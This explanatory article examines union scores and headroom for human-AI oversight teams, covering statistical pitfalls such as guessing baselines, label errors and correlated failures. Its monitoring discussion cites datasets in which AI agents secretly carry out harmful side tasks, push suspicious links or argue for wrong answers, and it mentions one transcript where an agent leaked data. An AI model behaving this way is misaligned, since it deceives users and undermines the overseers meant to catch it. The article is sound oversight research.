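# Scoring what a human-AI oversight team could have caught: union scores and their use in safety cases

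## What a union score measures and where the idea comes from

AI oversight means judging whether an AI system's outputs and actions are correct or acceptable, for example whether an answer is true, whether a conversation contains a deception, or whether an AI agent stayed within its instructions. The overseer can be a person or another AI system. When a person and an AI judge the same items separately, the union score is the share of items that at least one of them judged correctly.

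The score is counterfactual because it counts right answers whether or not anybody acted on them. "Counterfactual union scoring" is a descriptive name, not an established one. Papers use the terms "oracle", "headroom" or "complementarity potential", which have overlapping but slightly different meanings.

### Ten items, four cells

In an invented example, a reviewer reads ten transcripts of an AI agent at work and marks each one acceptable or unacceptable. In some of them, the agent did something its user had forbidden. A separate AI system marks the same transcripts, and neither sees the other's marks. Investigators then find out what really happened, and their findings become the reference answers, which count as correct for scoring. Each transcript falls into one of four cells.

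| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer right** | items 1, 2, 3, 4 | items 8, 9 |
| **Reviewer wrong** | items 5, 6, 7 | item 10 |

The reviewer got six items right and the AI seven. Write $b$ for the number of items both got right, $m$ for those only the machine got right, $h$ for those only the human got right, $z$ for those neither did, and $N$ for the total. Then

$$\text{union score} = \frac{b+m+h}{N} = 1-\frac{z}{N} = \frac{9}{10}.$$

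An oracle is an imaginary selector that always picks a right answer when one of the overseers has given it, so its accuracy is the union score. It has to be imaginary: a selector that reliable would already know the reference answers and would need no overseers. Headroom is the distance between the oracle and the best single overseer:

$$\text{headroom} = \text{union score} - \max\left(\frac{b+h}{N},\ \frac{b+m}{N}\right) = \frac{\min(h,m)}{N} = \frac{2}{10}.$$

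The oracle beats the AI by the number of items that only the human got right, and it beats the human by the number that only the AI got right. Its headroom over the better overseer therefore equals the smaller of these two disagreement cells. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) derive the same result in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They call the human-only cell the "opportunity" and the AI-only cell the "risk" because they consider a rule that starts from the AI's answer and sometimes substitutes the human's.

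Now let the reviewer and the AI confer and hand in one verdict per item. Say the pair is right on items 1 to 6, 8 and 9. They have rescued both items that the AI alone would have missed, and they have talked themselves out of item 7, which the AI had right. Team accuracy is 8/10, so

$$\text{realized gain} = \text{team accuracy} - \text{best single accuracy} = \frac{8}{10}-\frac{7}{10} = \frac{1}{10},$$

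$$\text{capture rate} = \frac{\text{realized gain}}{\text{headroom}} = \frac{1/10}{2/10} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

A positive realized gain means the pair has reached complementarity, where the team is more accurate than either member alone. The capture rate is a net figure, so a different pair that kept item 7 and rescued only item 8 would also score one half, without spoiling anything. The rate is negative when a team does worse than its best member and undefined when headroom is zero.

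### Absent knowledge and unused knowledge

The invented pair made two mistakes that need different repairs. Neither overseer had the right answer to item 10, so a designer would have to look for a stronger overseer or for evidence neither overseer had seen. On item 7, one overseer had the right answer but the pair discarded it, so the procedure for combining their answers needs repair. A team accuracy of 80% doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. Comparing it with the union score does, which is the main reason people who design oversight want the union score.

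Measurements on real tasks suggest that the unused part can be large. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including conversations that might contain lies and plans that might be unsafe for an agent to carry out. They compared the most common answer among three unassisted raters with the answer of Anthropic's model Sonnet. The human committees were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. The oracle score, the share of items on which at least one of the two was right, was 78.0%. The headroom was therefore 12.7 percentage points, which means the committees were right on more than a third of the items Sonnet got wrong.

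Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found less potential gain from combining human and AI answers. Their AI, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, was right on 68.9% of test items, while their human majorities were right on only 49.9%. The AI was wrong and the humans were right on 8.9% of items, so always choosing the better answer would have gained 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone. The best rule they tried for choosing between the two answers gained 0.4 points.

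A union score counts a lucky guess the same as an expert's correct verdict. On a yes/no item, a random guess is right half the time, so part of the score may reflect luck rather than knowledge. The score also can't be calculated from the two overseers' accuracies alone, because it depends on how often they fail on the same items. If each overseer is right 70% of the time, the headroom is zero when they fail on exactly the same items and 30 points when they never fail together.

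### The problem-solving group

Psychologists had earlier studied the same question in groups of people. In *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, Lorge and Solomon (1955) reexamined an experiment that Shaw had run about twenty years before. Shaw's students tried three puzzles, either alone or in groups of four. One puzzle was to ferry three missionaries and three cannibals across a river without ever letting the cannibals outnumber the missionaries. The groups did much better than the individuals, and Shaw credited the interaction among their members. Lorge and Solomon proposed a simpler explanation, that a group succeeds whenever it includes someone who could have solved the puzzle alone.

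If each person solves a puzzle with probability $p$, and the members of a group are independent of one another, then all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The group's chance of success is therefore

$$P_{\text{group}} = 1-(1-p)^n,$$

which is also the union score one would expect from $n$ interchangeable, independent overseers.

Lorge and Solomon tested the formula on Shaw's numbers. On a puzzle about three jealous husbands and their wives crossing a river, 3 of 21 individuals had succeeded. That gives $p \approx 0.14$ and a predicted group rate of 0.46, and 3 of 5 groups succeeded. On the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of discs without ever setting a larger one on a smaller, the predicted rate was 0.33 and 2 of 5 groups succeeded. Chance could easily account for either difference. No individual had solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, so the formula gives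 a group rate of zero, but 3 of the 5 groups solved it. Lorge and Solomon rejected the model for that puzzle.

With only five groups, the fact that the results didn't rule out the model on the other two puzzles isn't much evidence for it. The groups also solved all three puzzles more often than the formula predicted. Lorge and Solomon proposed a second model, in which a puzzle has two stages and a member who can do one stage may team up with a member who can do the other. It fits Shaw's figures closely, but they had chosen several of its parameters to make it fit.

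The part of the model that lasted is its baseline. In *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, a dissertation that tests the model, Hoppe notes the implication that a group can outperform an individual simply because it has more people, even if their interaction doesn't help. Any claim that discussion improves a group's performance therefore requires evidence that the group does better than its size alone would predict.

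The formula fails for human-AI pairs because it assumes that their errors are independent. With the two accuracies from Shi and colleagues, a version for unequal members gives a union score of $1-(1-0.625)(1-0.653)$, or 87.0%. The measured score was nine points lower, at 78.0%, because items that were hard for the people tended to be hard for Sonnet as well. Multiplying two error rates to estimate what a pair could catch will give too high an estimate whenever errors overlap like this.

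### Process loss

A second assumption in the title of the 1955 paper is that the problem is a "eureka" problem, meaning that people recognize the correct solution as soon as somebody finds it. If so, a group with one capable member gets the answer and can reach the union score. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, describe what may happen when people don't recognize the correct solution. They cite a 1954 study by Torrance of three-man Air Force crews who solved a problem together. Crews failed to adopt the right answer in one case out of ten when the pilot had found it beforehand, and in one case out of three when the gunner, the lowest-ranking member, had found it. A union score would have counted the answer in full in either case.

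The psychologist Ivan Steiner gave this kind of shortfall its name. Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, observed that researchers had often failed to distinguish what groups accomplish from what they have the ability to accomplish. His model, which he took further in a 1972 book, fits on one line, here as Jorgensen (1973), in *Group Size*, states it:

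$$\text{actual productivity} = \text{potential productivity} - \text{process losses}.$$

The meaning of potential productivity depends on the task. In Steiner's classification, judging an item is a disjunctive task, meaning that the group must settle on one of its members' proposals, so its potential equals the performance of its best member. Over a run of items, that potential is the union score if the best member is chosen separately for each item. Choosing one best member for the whole run gives the accuracy of the best single overseer instead. The ten-item pair had a potential of 9/10 and an actual score of 8/10, so its process loss was 1/10. As long as the team always chooses between its members' answers, headroom equals realized gain plus process loss.

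Process loss is the gap between a team's potential and its actual performance, so measuring it doesn't identify the cause. In a discussion of rope-pulling teams, Ingham (1974) attributed the gap to "faulty social process", a phrase that doesn't specify the fault. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck list several possible causes, including poor coordination and members who stop trying because their effort seems to make no difference. They also use a later version of the equation that adds process gains, because groups sometimes exceed the potential their members showed alone.

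There is also no standard amount by which to reduce a union score to predict how a real team will perform. In the experiment behind *The Task Space*, 1,231 participants worked on 20 tasks alone or in groups of three or six. Depending on the task, groups performed from three times worse to 60% better than the best individual working alone.

### Complementarity potential and complementarity effect

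Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, set up similar accounts for human-AI teams, in a form that also covers answers that are only partly wrong, such as an estimate of a house price. They start from losses. For item $i$, let $l_H^{(i)}$, $l_{AI}^{(i)}$ and $l_I^{(i)}$ measure how far the human's answer, the AI's answer and the integrated team answer fall from the truth, and let $L_H$, $L_{AI}$ and $L_I$ be the averages over all $N$ items. The complementarity potential is everything that the better member still gets wrong:

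$$CP = \min(L_H, L_{AI}) = CP^{inh} + CP^{coll}.$$

When the AI is the better member overall, the two parts are

$$CP^{inh} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\max\left(0,\ l_{AI}^{(i)}-l_H^{(i)}\right), \qquad CP^{coll} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\min\left(l_H^{(i)},\ l_{AI}^{(i)}\right),$$

and when the human is better, $H$ and $AI$ change places in the first formula. The inherent part is the improvement available from taking the weaker member's answer wherever it happens to be the better one. The collaborative part is the error that remains even after somebody has picked the better answer on every item. Only a team answer better than both members' could remove it.

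The complementarity effect is how much of the potential the team turned into results:

$$CE = \min(L_H, L_{AI}) - L_I = CE^{inh} + CE^{coll}.$$

Hemmer and colleagues define its two parts through a list of cases. With the AI as the better member, the cases condense to

$$CE^{inh} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max\left(0,\ l_{AI}^{(i)}-\max(l_I^{(i)}, l_H^{(i)})\right),$$

$$CE^{coll} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[\max\left(0,\ \min(l_H^{(i)}, l_{AI}^{(i)})-l_I^{(i)}\right)-\max\left(0,\ l_I^{(i)}-l_{AI}^{(i)}\right)\right].$$

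The subtraction at the end lowers the collaborative part whenever the AI was right and the team ended up wrong.

With plain right-or-wrong scoring, each loss is 0 or 1 and most of this framework reduces to the four cells. $CP^{inh}$ becomes the headroom. $CP^{coll}$ becomes the share of items that neither member got right, so the union score equals $1-CP^{coll}$. It therefore includes all of the inherent potential and none of the collaborative potential. Hemmer and colleagues illustrate their scheme with 25 hypothetical items. The AI gets 13 wrong, the human 15 and the team 9. Working alone, the human and the AI both fail on 5 of the items. Here is their example next to the ten transcripts.

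| Quantity | Ten transcripts | 25-item example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the better member | 7/10 | 12/25 |
| Union score, $1-CP^{coll}$ | 9/10 | 20/25 |
| Headroom, $CP^{inh}$ | 2/10 | 8/25 |
| Neither right, $CP^{coll}$ | 1/10 | 5/25 |
| Realized gain, $CE$ | 1/10 | 4/25 |
| Inherent part, $CE^{inh}$ | 2/10 | 3/25 |
| Collaborative part, $CE^{coll}$ | −1/10 | 1/25 |
| Capture rate | 1/2 | 1/2 |

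Hemmer and colleagues report that the team in their example realizes 31% of its potential, because they divide its gain of 4 items by all 13 of the AI's errors. The capture rate divides the same gain by the 8 errors that the human could have corrected, which gives 50%. Both calculations are valid, but a reader who compares percentages across papers has to check the denominator. The 50% also slightly overstates how well the team used the human's correct answers. The team used only 3 of those 8 answers, but it also got 3 items right that neither member had right alone and 2 items wrong that the AI had right, for a net gain of 4.

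*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) uses "reliance" for arrangements in which the final answer must be either the human's or the AI's. The union score is the ceiling for exactly these arrangements. The paper also stresses that all these measures require the reference answers, so they describe past performance and can't be used to decide whether to believe the human or the AI in the current case.

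### Choosing without the reference answers

A working procedure has to make that choice. One way is selective deferral, a rule that sends some items to the human and leaves the rest to the AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this delegation and discusses it as an alternative to having people and AI systems rate everything and then merging the ratings. The simplest rule that Xu and colleagues tried keeps the AI's answer if the AI's confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise uses the human's answer. They set the threshold on one part of their data and tested it on the rest. Such rules sometimes work. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI check facts, and combining the two sets of ratings according to the AI's confidence did better than either set alone.

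A deferral rule relies on the AI's stated confidence, which can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Confidence is calibrated if it matches average accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An AI that is right on 70% of items and reports 70% confidence on every one has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so a deferral rule can't use its confidence to pick out the 30% of items that should go to the human. Researchers often measure discrimination by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Xu and colleagues got an AUROC of about 0.50 on their three deception datasets with every confidence measure they tried.

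One could instead show the human the AI's answer and let the human decide, but this risks overreliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues found that showing the AI's explanation, confidence and label led to overreliance, while showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Overreliance is also why a union score requires overseers who judged alone. Once reviewers have read the AI's verdict, they start to repeat its errors, and the count no longer measures what a separate review would have found.

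Scores like these may appear in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the safety case includes a claim that the overseers will catch a certain share of harmful actions, a union score can support that claim only to the extent that something in the running system does the oracle's job.

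## Computing the score: a worked case and the choices behind it

Xu and colleagues reported how many items fell into each of the four cells, so anyone can recompute their union score by hand. The score depends heavily on choices made before the counting about which items to include, whose answer to treat as the human one, and how to judge whether an answer was right.

### Nine sources, 420 people and one model

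Xu and colleagues took 1,886 items from nine existing datasets. SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Search contain factual questions, QuALITY has questions about long stories, and the BIG-Bench items include logic puzzles and other reasoning tasks. GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam contain specialist questions. The other three datasets are transcripts of AI assistants that may be misbehaving. In SHADE-Arena, an agent may carry out a harmful side task while doing its user's task. In Hidden Agenda, a tutor may try to get the user to click a suspicious link or run hidden code. In Web of Lies, an assistant may argue for wrong answers. The overseer reads each transcript and answers yes or no when asked if the assistant's behavior is suspicious.

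The human overseers were lay people from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. After attention checks, 420 remained. Each answered about 18 items in a little under an hour. Three to five people answered each item, and their most common answer became the human verdict.

The AI overseer, GPT-5-mini, answered every item 20 times, and its most frequent answer became its verdict. For free-text questions, Xu and colleagues grouped answers that meant the same thing and used the largest group as the verdict. They dropped SimpleQA Verified from the comparison because the AI got 98.3% of it right, which left people almost nothing to correct. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 items to tune their deferral rules and kept the other 952 for testing.

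### The four cells

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human majority right** | 390 | 85 | 475 |
| **Human majority wrong** | 266 | 211 | 477 |
| **Total** | 656 | 296 | 952 |

The totals give the humans 49.9% accuracy and the AI 68.9%. The cells give the other two figures:

$$\text{union score} = \frac{390+266+85}{952} = 77.8\%, \qquad \text{headroom} = \frac{\min(85,\ 266)}{952} = 8.9\%.$$

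The headroom rests on 85 items, and another sample from the same sources would have produced a somewhat different number. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ items, its 95% limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{c^2}{2n} \pm c\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{c^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{c^2}{n}}, \qquad c = 1.96.$$

With $\hat p = 85/952$ the limits are 7.3% and 10.9%, or about 69 to 104 items.

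That interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the items as unrelated. Xu and colleagues chose up to six SHADE-Arena transcripts from each of 26 tasks, and a rater or model that misunderstands a task may misjudge several of its transcripts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for related groups of questions. These can be more than three times as large as the naive ones, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such calculations. Tripling the standard error would widen the interval to roughly 3.5% to 14%, though an increase that large would be extreme for this mixture of datasets.

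### Headroom by dataset

Xu and colleagues also reported each dataset's accuracies and union score, which determine the cell counts. The intervals are again Wilson intervals, rounded to whole points.

| Dataset | Items | Only human right | Only AI right | Union score | Headroom, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 180 | 11 | 42 | 92.8% | 6.1 (3–11) |
| QuALITY | 180 | 16 | 51 | 89.4% | 8.9 (6–14) |
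| BIG-Bench | 232 | 16 | 90 | 68.5% | 6.9 (4–11) |
| GPQA Diamond | 88 | 9 | 30 | 78.4% | 10.2 (5–18) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 88 | 5 | 11 | 25.0% | 5.7 (2–13) |
| Hidden Agenda | 60 | 7 | 6 | 93.3% | 10.0 (5–20) |
| SHADE-Arena | 64 | 14 | 24 | 79.7% | 21.9 (14–33) |
| Web of Lies | 60 | 7 | 12 | 93.3% | 11.7 (6–22) |

Hidden Agenda is the only dataset where the humans did better than the AI, getting 50 items right to the AI's 49. Its headroom is therefore the six items that only the AI got right. Xu and colleagues list a gain of 11.7 points for this dataset because they measure every gain from the AI's accuracy.

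The transcript datasets make up 19% of the items and a third of the human-only cell. They are the closest of the eight to actual oversight work, but SHADE-Arena's 21.9 points come from only 14 transcripts, some of which may be lucky guesses, so the figure is too uncertain to treat as the main result. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against textbook error bars for samples smaller than a few hundred items, and every dataset here except BIG-Bench has fewer than 200.

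### One rater or a majority

The 49.9% is the accuracy of a small committee's majority vote. When Xu and colleagues scored each person's answers separately, human accuracy fell to 43.5%. They give union scores computed both ways for 122 test items on which the AI had low confidence. The headroom on these items was 15.6 points with majority votes and 12.0 with single raters.

Voting doesn't always raise the union score. Suppose that each of three raters has probability $q$ of being right on a particular yes/no item, independently of the others. The chance that the item counts as a human success depends on the scoring rule:

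$$\text{one rater: } q, \qquad \text{majority of three: } 3q^2-2q^3, \qquad \text{any of three: } 1-(1-q)^3.$$

A majority vote raises the chance of success from 70% to 78% at $q=0.7$, but lowers it from 30% to 22% at $q=0.3$, because the others usually outvote the one person who saw the problem. Headroom over a strong AI comes from items the AI got wrong, and many of those are hard for people too. On Liar's Bench, a set of conversations in which an AI may be deceiving its user, Shi and colleagues found that committees were slightly more accurate than single raters (46.9% against 45.8%), but had a lower union score with Sonnet (61.5% against 63.2%).

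The any-of-three rule would give 66% at $q=0.3$, but it measures a different quantity, the union of four overseers. Someone would also still have to work out which of the three people to believe.

Committee size also matters. Shi and colleagues at first left answers from an earlier round of data collection in one comparison group. That group had 7.26 answers per question on FACTS Search, compared with about 3.15 in the other groups, and it looked better simply because more people were voting. They removed the extra answers and warned that anyone running this kind of study could make the same mistake.

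A safety case should use the score that matches the planned review arrangement. If one reviewer will read each transcript, that is the single-rater score, even if a committee's score looks better.

The AI's answer needs the same care, because a model can give different answers to the same question. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), the union score of two AI models ranged from 95.2% to 98.0% depending on which single answer per question was counted. Taking the most frequent of 20 answers, as Xu and colleagues did, removes most of that variation.

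### Deciding that an answer is right

Scoring a multiple-choice answer is simple. For a free-text answer, a person or a program has to decide whether it matches the reference answer, and that decision can be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the general relation. If an overseer's true accuracy is $\theta$, and the grader accepts a share $s$ of right answers and a share $\alpha$ of wrong ones, the measured accuracy is

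$$r = s\theta + \alpha(1-\theta).$$

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports the numbers needed for this calculation for long legal answers. Human raters accepted 72.0% of an AI's answers. In 10.8% of all answers, an AI grader rejected what the humans had accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted what they had rejected. If we take the human raters as correct, $s$ is 0.85 and $\alpha$ is 0.03, so an AI that was right 72% of the time would score 62%.

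The effect on a union score can be worse than this ten-point loss suggests. Suppose a grader with $s=0.85$ marks both overseers' answers and makes its mistakes on each independently. When both are right, it has a $0.85 \times 0.15$, or about 13%, chance of accepting the human's answer and rejecting the AI's. Those items would land in the human-only cell, and the union score would count each of them as a human correction of an AI error.

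Short answers are much easier to grade. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people labeled 400 of them, and an AI grader agreed with each person about as closely as the two people agreed with each other. Most grading problems should therefore come from long answers and from formatting. Shi and colleagues had a formatting problem on a quiz about cultures around the world. Their program was written for answers in the form "1: TRUE" and silently discarded those written "1. TRUE". This removed 25.8% of the answers from people working without AI assistance, and almost none from one of the assisted groups, whose interface controlled the format.

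### Raters who could ask another AI

A union score assumes that each overseer judged alone. Xu and colleagues told their raters that they could use the internet and AI tools, as long as they didn't rely only on AI. They also disabled copying and pasting. They don't report how many raters used the internet or AI tools.

Evidence from other studies gives only a rough idea of how often raters might ask a chatbot. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI-written answers, such as pasted text. They flagged under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, a competing site. Prolific's low figure is somewhat reassuring, but those participants were answering a short survey about drones, and nobody had told them they could use AI. A rater who has explicit permission and is facing a graduate chemistry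 question has a much stronger reason to ask a chatbot.

This could bias the score in either direction, and the counts are not enough to tell which. If raters had copied GPT-5-mini's own answers on a random fifth of the items, the human-only cell would have shrunk by a fifth, and the 8.9 points would have been about 11 without copying. If they had asked a stronger model, some of the 85 "human" corrections would be that model's. The data would then show that two AI systems complement each other, and a developer could get the same benefit without hiring anyone.

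Allowing AI tools is acceptable, since real reviewers will probably have them. The score then describes a person using particular tools, so a report has to list them.

### Mixing easy and hard datasets

If human and AI errors had been independent across all 952 items, the human-only cell would have held about $475 \times 296/952 = 148$ items, but it held 85. Similar blind spots in people and GPT-5-mini could explain only part of this shortfall, because pooling the datasets inflates the expected count. Both did well on FACTS Search and badly on Humanity's Last Exam, so their pooled results are correlated even if they fail on unrelated items within each dataset. Calculating the expected count for each dataset and adding the results gives 114, so differences between datasets account for slightly more than half of the shortfall. On SHADE-Arena the pattern reverses, with 14 human-only transcripts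 where independence predicts about 11.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) describes the same effect among AI models, which can look alike simply because they succeed on the same easy questions and fail on the same hard ones. Once the analysis accounted for question difficulty, the apparent similarity shrank considerably or reversed.

Pooling also makes the headroom depend on which datasets are included. It is 15.2% for the three transcript datasets alone, with the AI's accuracy as the baseline, and 7.4% for the other five. Restoring SimpleQA Verified would lower the overall figure to at most 7.8%, because the AI made only three errors on its 180 test items. Shi and colleagues likewise looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. Selecting items this way makes sense for studying how to combine judgments, but the resulting headroom is not an estimate of what people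 would add on ordinary transcripts.

A pooled score can also include gains that don't require choosing between overseers item by item. In Shi and colleagues' test data, one dataset asks whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse. Humans were right on 84.7% of its items and Sonnet on 78.3%, and the union score was 88.3%. Sonnet was the better overseer across all the datasets combined, so the pooled headroom includes the full 10-point gap between Sonnet and the union score on this one. Giving the whole dataset to the humans would have gained 6.5 of those points.

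### When the right answer is always Option 1

The source file for GPQA Diamond lists the correct answer first, and Xu and colleagues' interface kept that order, so every correct answer was Option 1. When they checked for bias, they found that raters chose Option 1 on GPQA 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% on other multiple-choice datasets. They took the difference as a sign that position had influenced the raters, though not enough to dominate their answers.

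The comparison can't establish that. Since Option 1 was always correct, 38.2% is also the raters' accuracy, and people who knew more than a quarter of the answers would have produced the same excess. The other datasets aren't a reliable baseline either, because their questions had two to eleven options.

There is some reason to doubt the score. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how GPQA's creators tested all 448 questions on skilled non-experts. The non-experts had web access, spent an average of over 30 minutes per question, and got 34% right. The Diamond subset keeps only questions that most of them got wrong. Xu and colleagues' lay raters did better on this harder subset, even though the interface nudged them to finish within ten minutes. Position or AI tools could explain this.

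GPQA supplies only 9 of the 85 human-only items, so even if all nine were artefacts, the pooled headroom would drop only from 8.9% to 8.0%. But nobody should quote GPQA's own headroom of 10.2 points without a rerun in shuffled order. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that results from the original answer order of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, shouldn't support a claim of strong headroom.

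### When the reference answer is wrong

Wrong reference answers can make headroom appear where there is none. If a perfect AI is paired with a human who errs on 20% of yes/no items, the true headroom is zero because the AI needs no correcting. But if 5% of the labels are wrong at random, the scoring marks the AI wrong on all of those items and the human right on the ones where the human made a mistake. This creates false headroom on $0.05 \times 0.20$, or 1%, of all items.

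| | True value | Measured with 5% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 100% | 95% |
| Human accuracy | 80% | 77% |
| Union score | 100% | 96% |
| Headroom | 0 points | 1 point |

In general, a flipped yes/no label turns each right verdict into a wrong one and each wrong verdict into a right one, so it swaps the two disagreement cells. Let $h$ and $m$ be the true shares of items that only the human and only the AI got right, and let $e$ be the share of wrong labels. If the label errors are unrelated to both overseers' errors, the measured human-only share is

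$$h' = (1-e)h + em, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h'-h = e(m-h).$$

The spurious part grows with the gap between the two overseers, so it is largest where the AI is far ahead of the human and the human's contribution is most in doubt. It shrinks with more answer options, because the human has to pick the same wrong option as the answer key. With four equally tempting options, the 1 point in the example falls to a third of a point.

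Bad labels also make up a growing share of an AI's counted errors as the AI improves. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image-recognition benchmarks, 31% to 48% of the five most accurate models' errors, depending on the benchmark, were on images flagged as mislabeled. Something similar may affect the specialist questions here. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, confirming 668 as they stood, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. GPQA Diamond is cleaner. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) classed only 7 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions as unreliable, based on expert validators' disagreements with the question writers.

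SHADE-Arena's labels most deserve a second look because that dataset has the largest headroom. Xu and colleagues labeled a transcript deceptive if the agent completed its harmful side task, and non-deceptive if it did the main task but not the harmful one. An agent that did the main task but tried and failed to sabotage something is therefore labeled non-deceptive. If the AI overseer notices the attempt and the human doesn't, the transcript goes into the human-only cell, even though the AI made the right call for oversight purposes. Shi and colleagues found a SHADE-Arena transcript of this kind. The model had called it suspicious, and when they read it they saw that the agent had leaked data, contrary to what the label implied. One transcript doesn't show how common the problem is, but there are only 14 human-only items, so a few mislabeled ones would matter.

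Rechecking 85 items is a modest job, but checking only those would bias the result downward, because a wrong label can also hide a real human correction in the AI-only cell. Label errors may also be unevenly distributed. In *RePOPE* (2025), which relabeled yes/no questions about objects in images, one part of the benchmark had so many wrong "yes" labels that correcting them nearly doubled most models' count of false alarms. An audit should therefore cover every item in the smaller disagreement cell and a random sample of the other three cells.

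### What a report should state

Published human baselines often lack the details that these checks need. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports, of which 49 gave a human baseline and only one gave the raters' time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. A union score needs those facts and several more:

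- All four cell counts, pooled and by dataset, with an interval for the headroom that allows for related items.
- How the researchers chose the items, including any they dropped because an overseer did too well.
- Who the raters were, how long they had and which tools they could use, including AI.
- How many people judged each item, and whether the human answer is one person's or a vote.
- The AI model, the number of answers it gave per item and the rule for reducing them to one.
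- Who or what graded free-text answers, with error rates for human and AI answers separately.
- Whether the order of answer options was random.
- What the reference answers record, and what a recheck of the disagreements found.

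## Subtracting what guessing would give

A report can state all of this and still present a union score that mostly reflects guessing. Adding an overseer, however bad, can't lower the union score, because an item that one member got right still counts when another gets it wrong. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) proves this for groups of language models, and also that a given model's contribution can shrink but never grow as others join the group. A majority vote can get worse as members are added, since useless members can outvote a good one.

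### Coins, contrarians and stuck alarms

Suppose an AI judges yes/no items with accuracy $a$, and a coin replaces the human reviewer. The coin is right on about half of the items the AI got wrong, so

$$\text{union score} = a+\frac{1-a}{2}.$$

If the human guesses by coin flip, an AI with 70% accuracy reaches an expected union score of 85%, which is 15 points of headroom without the human reading a transcript.

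On yes/no items, a contrarian who always gives the opposite of the AI's answer does better still. The contrarian is right whenever the AI is wrong, so the union score is 100% for any $a$, even though the contrarian's answers add no information to the AI's. Any disagreement counts as a success for the union, because one of the two overseers has to be right.

An alarm that marks every transcript suspicious catches every deception the AI missed. If missed deceptions are the AI's only errors, the union score is again 100%. The alarm's own accuracy can also look respectable. Of the 106 SHADE-Arena transcripts that Xu and colleagues used, 71 were deceptive, so the alarm would have been right on 67% of the transcripts, compared with 59.4% for GPT-5-mini.

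With more answer options, luck helps less. If each item has $K$ options and $n$ guessers pick at random, independently of one another and of the AI, then

$$\text{union score} = 1-(1-a)\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^n.$$

For an AI with 70% accuracy, the formula gives these scores:

| Guessers added | Yes/no | Four options | 1,000 possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 96.3% | 87.3% | 70.1% |
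| 10 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 70.3% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 72.9% |

### The deception headroom against a coin

SHADE-Arena has the largest headroom of Xu and colleagues' datasets, and all of its items are yes/no questions. They don't report a guessing baseline for the union, so the comparison here is a calculation from their published percentages. On the 64 test transcripts, the AI was right on 57.8% and the union score was 79.7%. A coin in place of the human committees would have given

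$$57.8\% + \frac{42.2\%}{2} = 78.9\%.$$

The committees beat the coin by 0.8 points, or half a transcript. Voting doesn't change this baseline, because the majority of three coin flips has the same odds as one flip. The headroom's 95% interval of 14 to 33 points excludes zero, but that doesn't rule out guessing, because a coin's headroom would have been 21.1 points.

Across all three deception datasets, the AI was wrong on 49 items, and humans were right on 28 of these. Guessing by coin flip would give 24.5 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{49 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = 3.5$. The human result is one standard deviation above that average, and guessing would do at least as well about one time in five. Humans would have needed 31 correct answers to beat guessing at the usual 5% level. If people really are right on 57% of such items, as they were here, a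 study would need around 300 AI errors for an 80% chance of distinguishing their answers from guesses.

Xu and colleagues interpret the same numbers more optimistically. They say the deception datasets hold a disproportionate share of the opportunity because they supply a third of the human-only cell. The question format alone could produce that share. A guesser is right on half of the AI's errors when the question is yes/no, on a quarter when there are four options, and on almost none when the answer is free text. On FACTS Search, a free-text dataset, people were right on 11 of the AI's 24 errors. This is much better evidence of human knowledge than the 14 of 27 they got right on SHADE-Arena.

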